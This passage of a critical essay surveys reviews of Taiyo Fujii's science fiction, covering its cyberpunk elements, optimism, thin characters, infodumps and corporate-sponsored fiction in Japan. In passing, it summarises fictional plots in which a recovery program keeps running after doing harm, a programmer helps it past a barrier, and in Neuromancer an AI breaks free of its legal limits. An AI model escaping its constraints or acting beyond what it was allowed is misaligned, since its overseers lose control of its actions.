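The collapse of the Internet is harder to reconcile with Fujii's view that runaway accidents are unrealistic, because it was an accident, at least in *Gene Mapper*. In the TrueNet story, the recovery program keeps running after it has done harm. Fujii writes about such accidents quite often. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction names "integral accidents" among the risks that run through his work, a phrase that recalls the French theorist Paul Virilio's argument that whoever invents the ship also invents the shipwreck. Fujii himself described *Orbital Cloud* to Gizmodo as a novel about orbital debris and Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction in which fragments hit satellites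 and create more fragments. This too can happen without anyone intending it.

His interviews suggest a reply. Both stories begin after the Internet has collapsed and follow the people who have to live and work in the aftermath. Nobody with greater mastery steps in to fix the problem, so technicians must deal with it, which is close to what he told Lupo about standing firm. His remarks on vaccines also help. If discipline takes a generation to grow, the people using a new technology will be inexperienced for a while, and serious accidents are likely during that time. Engineers get better at preventing them as they learn what can go wrong. This version of the argument is more plausible than the one he gave in 2017, but he would have to drop the claim that such accidents don't really happen.

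Takasawa doesn't fit even this version well. He has had a generation since the Lockout to learn, yet he still helps the recovery program. He wonders whether caring about the result is part of his job, and not caring enough was one of the three faults Fujii found unrealistic in other people's heroes. His companion voices a worry, as Fujii later recommended, but Takasawa ignores it.

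## Do critics see cyberpunk, and does the optimism convince them?

Takasawa would fit easily into a cyberpunk story, and some critics see cyberpunk in Fujii's other work too. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds "a cynical application of the tropes of Cyberpunk" in his fiction, and Publishers Weekly's 2015 review of *Gene Mapper* calls it "a new kind of cyberpunk novel". Other readers found the novel hopeful. Iain Maloney, reviewing it for the magazine *Shoreline of Infinity*, thinks Fujii built "a potential utopia" from what looked like the makings of a dystopia. Gizmodo's interviewer was a little surprised to find it far more optimistic than Paolo Bacigalupi's *The Windup Girl* (2009), which it resembles in regional setting, content and style.

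The encyclopedia entry sums up Fujii's career, while the other three critics were writing about one novel. A cyberpunk story can also still end well.

### Fujii beside *Neuromancer*

Whether Fujii writes cyberpunk depends partly on how broadly a critic uses the word. Jared Shurin, who edited *The Big Book of Cyberpunk*, told Bishop, in *The Best Cyberpunk Novels*, that the genre focuses on the near future and the impact of technology on human affairs. All of Fujii's novels fit that description, but so does a lot of fiction that nobody calls cyberpunk. Strange Matters' *Retro Shock* defines the genre more narrowly, as dystopian futures in which corporations have more power than governments. Gibson's *Neuromancer* is a useful test of that definition.

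Case and Hayashida have very different working lives. Case's former employers caught him stealing from them and damaged his nervous system so that he could no longer enter the matrix. A new employer pays for the repair, but also has sacs of poison planted in his blood vessels to make sure he finishes the job. Hayashida is a freelancer, whom Maloney calls "something of an artist living in symbiosis with corporate Japan", a laid-back man who is proud of his work. But he isn't rich. Nicoll points out that his rooms are cramped and bare and look pleasant only through virtual reality, and that he accepts this because he can't change it. A cyberpunk writer might well have used the same rooms to show what the economy had done to him. The hero of *Tokyo no Ko*, a teenager with a black-market identity, is much closer to the usual cyberpunk outsider.

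Fujii gives companies plenty of power too. L&B owns the seed that much of the world eats, but Hayashida wants its crops to succeed and never has to bring the company down. In *Orbital Cloud*, governments are firmly in charge, and the heroes work with them. M. A. Orthofer, reviewing the novel for the website Complete Review, was amused by how often organizational hierarchies get in the way when somebody needs to act fast. Fujii usually complains that institutions are slow and don't listen, which is milder than the cyberpunk complaint that they are predatory. *Hello World*, with its government propaganda, is harsher.

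Fujii's characters also use networks differently from Case, who loves the matrix because it lets him escape his body, which he thinks of as "meat". They mostly depend on networks for ordinary things, such as payments, translations and satellite data, and somebody has to maintain those networks. Publishers Weekly probably meant this by a new kind of cyberpunk, since in the same sentence it praises the novel as "well grounded in the physical world and modern computing".

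Fujii's novels differ most from *Neuromancer* in their endings. Case helps an artificial intelligence break free of its legal limits and merge with another to become the most powerful mind on Earth, but his own life hardly changes. He buys new equipment and goes back to work. *Gene Mapper*, as Maloney reads it, stops as people lay the foundations of a better society. *Orbital Cloud* also has a hopeful frame. Strange Horizons describes how Fujii places the story between two images of Earth, the "Earthrise" photograph from Apollo 8 and a live three-dimensional picture from eighty thousand cameras.

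The TrueNet story is the exception, because it ends very much like *Neuromancer*. In both, a programmer helps a machine past a barrier without knowing what it will do afterward. Case does so under threat of poisoning, but Takasawa volunteers. The encyclopedia's summary of Fujii fits this story better than it fits either translated novel, which may be why he sounds darker in the encyclopedia than in the reviews.

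### Cynical about systems, hopeful about people

One way to reconcile the critics is to apply "cynical" to the condition of Fujii's systems and "hopeful" to how his people behave. The encyclopedia supports the first half by comparing him to Neal Stephenson and Ma Boyong, who both satirize those who end up running a network. Stephenson's best-known novel, *Snow Crash* (1992), has a hacker hero who delivers pizza for the Mafia, and Ma's story "The City of Silence" is set in a state where people online may use only words from an approved list. Neither comparison implies that Fujii thinks badly of the people who repair networks.

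Nick Mamatas, the editor who published Fujii in English, has noted both darkness and optimism in his fiction. In a 2015 announcement on SciFi Japan, he said that *Gene Mapper* explored the "darker side" of bioengineering. In *It's the ORBITAL CLOUD Giveaway contest!*, Mamatas (2017) told readers of that first novel that they already knew what Fujii was about, including "a positive outlook on humanity". The two descriptions are compatible, since the first is about a technology and the second is about people, although Mamatas was selling a book each time.

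In a comment that StoryBundle quotes, Maloney wrote that Fujii's hope is not in technology but in our making "the right choices about how to wield it." In his *Shoreline of Infinity* review, Maloney puts more trust in technology. He writes that Fujii sees human history as the process by which technology has made the average life better, with more of the same to come. The comment fits *Gene Mapper* better, because engineers and saboteurs in the novel use much the same science and the outcome depends on what they choose to do with it.

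The distinction doesn't hold everywhere. Takasawa behaves badly, and the utopia that Maloney finds in *Gene Mapper* depends on a system as well as on good people. He says the novel's central ideal is to treat all information like open-source software, whose code is published so that anyone can inspect and change it. Under this ideal, nobody should keep knowledge from the public, and humanity should decide what to do with it. Maloney calls this science fiction "post-Snowden and post-WikiLeaks", although Fujii published the first version of the novel in 2012, a year before Edward Snowden's leaks.

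Openness would help with L&B's rice, because outsiders could check the seed themselves instead of trusting a logo. But a saboteur could study the published design too. Nicoll notices that the novel is full of moments when a technology is released that can't be taken back, and Hayashida is too busy with his task to panic. One of the book's inventions, malicious code hidden in DNA, had become real a few weeks before Nicoll's review in August 2017. Open information is a reasonable hope for a world where most people mean well and the few who don't can only do limited damage, but that isn't quite the world *Gene Mapper* describes.

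Two reviewers find a more cautious and more believable hope in the book. Ash Brown, who reviewed it on the blog Experiments in Manga, grew up in a farming community and knew the arguments over engineered crops. Brown calls the outlook largely optimistic but the society "believably imperfect", and thinks the tension between great harm and great benefit drives the novel. In Brown's reading, people will make mistakes but innovation will continue "as long as humanity is able to survive them", which is a large condition. Nicoll goes further and treats Hayashida's calm as a matter of duty. If the world collapses later, it won't be because Hayashida failed to do his part. A reader can admire that sense of duty without expecting the future to be good.

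The most enthusiastic remarks about Fujii's cheerfulness compare him with writers of very bleak books, so he could be much more hopeful than they are and still be fairly worried. One of these books is Paolo Bacigalupi's *The Windup Girl*, in which companies control food with sterile seed after engineered plagues have ruined the world's crops, and the sea floods Bangkok at the end. Lingen calls *Orbital Cloud* about a million times, then a billion times, more cheerful than Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist who has lost faith in humanity invites aliens to invade.

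### Thin characters

Publishers Weekly reviewed *Orbital Cloud* in May 2017 and liked the space tether, but thought Fujii had burdened a clever idea with "a cast of implausible characters and a poorly realized setting". The magazine had reviewed *Gene Mapper* favorably, but its reviews are unsigned, so the difference may only reflect a change of reviewer.

Several other reviewers found the characters thin but minded less. The Strange Horizons reviewer at times wanted more character development, then decided that it wasn't the point, because human brains and the technology they produce were "the true main characters". Lingen writes that the characters mainly exist to serve the speculation, and adds, "And that's okay." SF in Translation found the cast of *Gene Mapper* "unsatisfyingly flat" but still recommended it as a novel of ideas.

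This is a good defense against the charge of thinness, since plenty of good science fiction has simple characters. It doesn't answer Publishers Weekly's complaint that people in the book act for no reason the reader can see, because even a thinly drawn character can act sensibly. Ken Liu offers a better answer in the endorsement VIZ Media used, where he praises the "authenticity and passion" with which Fujii describes space enthusiasts. It is a publisher's blurb, but Liu is specific, and Fujii did base Kazumi on a friend from that community. The enthusiasts may well be more believable than the spies. Orthofer mentions a North Korean agent with no fingerprints, and thinks the secret services in general are "perhaps a bit too good to be true".

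Thin characters are also a bigger problem for Fujii than for most writers of hard science fiction, because if his hope lies in how people behave, readers need to understand why they behave well. The villains have a similar problem. Nicoll finds the antagonists of *Gene Mapper* cartoonish, and SF in Translation wanted to know more about the saboteurs' motives. People have serious reasons to object to one company owning the seed that feeds millions, and a novel with weak opponents makes engineered crops easier to defend than they should be. Fujii did much better with Shiraishi in *Orbital Cloud*, because his grievance is real.

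### Explanations and errors

Nicoll's other main complaint about *Gene Mapper* is its infodumps, passages that stop the story to explain background or technology. He says the book "groans" under them, and that they would matter less in a novel the length of *Orbital Cloud*. He suggests that Fujii could have learned from John M. Ford, an American writer known for leaving readers to work things out. Brown makes the same complaint about the opening chapters but thinks Fujii soon fits the details into the story.

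Whether this is a fault depends largely on the reader. Lingen warns that anyone who hates calculations about orbital dynamics will "straight-up hate" *Orbital Cloud*. The Strange Horizons reviewer, who claims to shiver at the word "calculus", enjoyed it anyway, because the threat to the satellites is clear even to readers who can't follow the mathematics. Lunan followed all the orbital material and got lost only in the computing. Fujii also has a reason to explain so much, since his plots depend on someone working out what has gone wrong, and readers can't appreciate the solution unless they understand the problem. That doesn't excuse the explanations of side matters, which Orthofer also noticed, though he found them colorful enough.

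The errors are harder to defend. Publishers Weekly objects to inaccuracies in the setting of *Orbital Cloud* without listing any. Orthofer finds it unrealistic that, well into the crisis, no organization outside the main cast sees the tethers as a threat. He also doubts that North Korea would care so much what other countries thought. Nicoll doubts that *Gene Mapper*'s world could have twelve billion people by 2036, and he is right, since the United Nations expects about nine billion. He also calls the collapse of the Internet implausible and unnecessary to the plot. It may be unnecessary to the mystery, but without it the novel would have no TrueNet and would lose the parallel between a replaced network and replaced crops.

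Lingen attributes some of the oddities to Fujii's American characters dealing with one another according to Japanese assumptions about how groups work. She found this useful because it showed her, as an American, what people elsewhere must see when American writers do the same to them. Giving foreign characters the assumptions of one's own culture is still a mistake, but English-language science fiction writers make it all the time.

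### The rescue and the speeches

Lunan thinks readers will inevitably compare *Orbital Cloud* with Andy Weir's *The Martian*, in which an astronaut stranded on Mars survives by solving one technical problem after another. He considers Michael Crichton a fairer comparison, because Fujii's characters fight each other through machines, while Weir's hero struggles against nature. This difference affects how much engineers can achieve, because an opponent like Shiraishi can change plans when somebody finds a solution.

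Lunan is also less convinced by the family tie between Shiraishi and Akari and by the lucky missile shot, which he calls a "deus ex machina". He thinks Fujii could hardly avoid the shot after making the weapon seem unstoppable, and he treats it as a minor flaw in a gripping book. It is minor if the novel is only a thriller, but it does more damage to the idea that engineers prevent disasters, because luck plays a large part in preventing this one.

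Nobody has really answered Publishers Weekly's complaint about the "awkwardly cheesy inspirational speeches" at the end. Reviewers are also divided over the blog posts that Judy Smark writes from the orbital hotel. In one she recalls how the "Earthrise" photograph brought people together during the Cold War, and Strange Horizons takes the thought seriously. Orthofer finds her annoying and her posts disappointing, though he likes the change of tone. He gave the novel a B, praising the science but concluding that Fujii treats many interesting ideas "too simplistically". He mentions unequal access to space, a problem that a speech about our shared planet does little to solve for countries that can't afford a rocket.

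### Fujii in Japan

English readers know Japanese opinion of Fujii mostly through prizes, which show that people liked a book but not why. Seiun voters in particular have broad tastes. Two of the shortlists that included him, reported in Loo's *Shoji Kawamori, Kia Asamiya, Naoyuki Kato Nominated for Seiun Sci-Fi Awards* (2020) and The Outerhaven's *Nominations for the 52nd Seiun Sci Fi Awards Announced* (2021), range from established science fiction writers such as Issui Ogawa to the popular series *The Irregular at Magic High School*. But his nominations for untranslated books suggest that his standing in Japan rests on more than the two hopeful novels available in English.

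Fujii's optimism looks more unusual beside other Japanese fiction of the period. He started writing after the Fukushima meltdowns of 2011, which Kristina Iwata-Weickgenannt of Nagoya University says were followed by a surge of dystopian novels. In the German Institute for Japanese Studies' *Imagined Futures in Japan & Beyond* (2024), a collection of workshop abstracts, she writes that these novels invariably portray a contaminated and often authoritarian world, and that what used to count as progress increasingly looks like a sign of catastrophe. In Yōko Tawada's *Kentōshi*, published in the same year as *Orbital Cloud*, Japan has given up electricity and cut itself off from other countries, and its children are too frail to look after themselves.

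Fujii's optimism was less unusual outside literature. Another speaker at the workshop, Michaela Oberwinkler, refers to a prevailing belief in Japanese society that new technologies inherently improve people's lives. If she is right, Fujii disagreed with many of his fellow novelists, but much of the public and most technology companies already shared his optimism.

### Fiction for technology companies

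Some of those companies, including Sony and the telecommunications group NTT, now run "sci-fi prototyping" programs, which commission stories about how people might live with a future technology. According to the German Institute for Japanese Studies, the companies use the stories to make the public more willing to accept what they are developing.

*Japan's Future Imaginaries of Extended Reality* describes Mueller's research project on 30 Japanese novels about extended reality (virtual and augmented reality), including Fujii's *Gene Mapper*. Six of the 30, including another by Fujii, come from programs at Sony and NTT that commission fiction. Mueller reads the novels closely and uses software to find recurring themes in more than 10,000 news articles about the same technologies. She wants to know how commissioned novels differ from independent ones, and whether they deal with problems as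 well as benefits.

The German Institute for Japanese Studies' current description of the work, *Negotiating the Cyberphysical*, is blunter about the companies' motives, listing marketing and "ideological legitimation" among the uses that corporations and the state make of science fiction. A hopeful novelist is useful for both. Fujii didn't get his optimism from a sponsor, since he wrote and published *Gene Mapper* on his own, but a company can choose writers who already hold the views it wants.

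A writer can work with officials or companies without becoming tame. Volker Elis, also at the 2024 workshop, describes how the novelist Sakyō Komatsu helped plan Expo 1970 in Osaka and brought an "apocalyptic undercurrent" to it. Three years later Komatsu published *Japan Sinks*, in which the whole country disappears into the sea.

Fiction can also help readers question what companies promise. Mueller's *Working the Metaverse*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, uses the example of Keiichirō Hirano's novel *Honshin* (2021). Companies and ministries present virtual workplaces as good for workers, while Hirano shows service workers whose avatars and wearable devices make them easier to exploit. Mueller says that fiction about such ordinary paid work is rare. *Gene Mapper* includes some. Hayashida attends meetings as an avatar while software hides his emotions, and he seems content with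 this. His own job, making crops look reassuring from space, is also a form of corporate publicity.
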